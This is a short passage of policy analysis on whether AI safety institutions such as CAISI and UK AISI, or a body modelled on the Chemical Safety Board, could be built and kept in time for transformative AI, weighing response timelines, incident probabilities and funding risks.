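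The argument that capacity begun after an incident would come too late largely fails if transformative AI arrives in the late 2040s. Even a body that took as long to set up as the Chemical Safety Board would be ready, and there would probably be several incidents to learn from. If each incident had an independent one-in-three chance of producing useful capacity, the chance that at least one of three would do so is about 70 per cent. Keeping the capacity might be harder than building it. An American body founded in 2027 would have to survive five presidential elections before 2047, and CISA's recent cuts show how quickly an agency can shrink.

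Whether capacity would be ready for the early 2030s depends on how fast the government moves. If the deadline is January 2033, a five-year response would finish a year early, and a seven-year response, at the top of GAO's range, would finish a year late. The United States and Britain should be able to respond in less than five years, because CAISI and UK AISI already test frontier models and mainly need more people and stronger powers. But expanding the teams still requires an appropriation. Another year like 2026, with serious incidents and no new money for CAISI, would use up the one-year margin of a five-year response.
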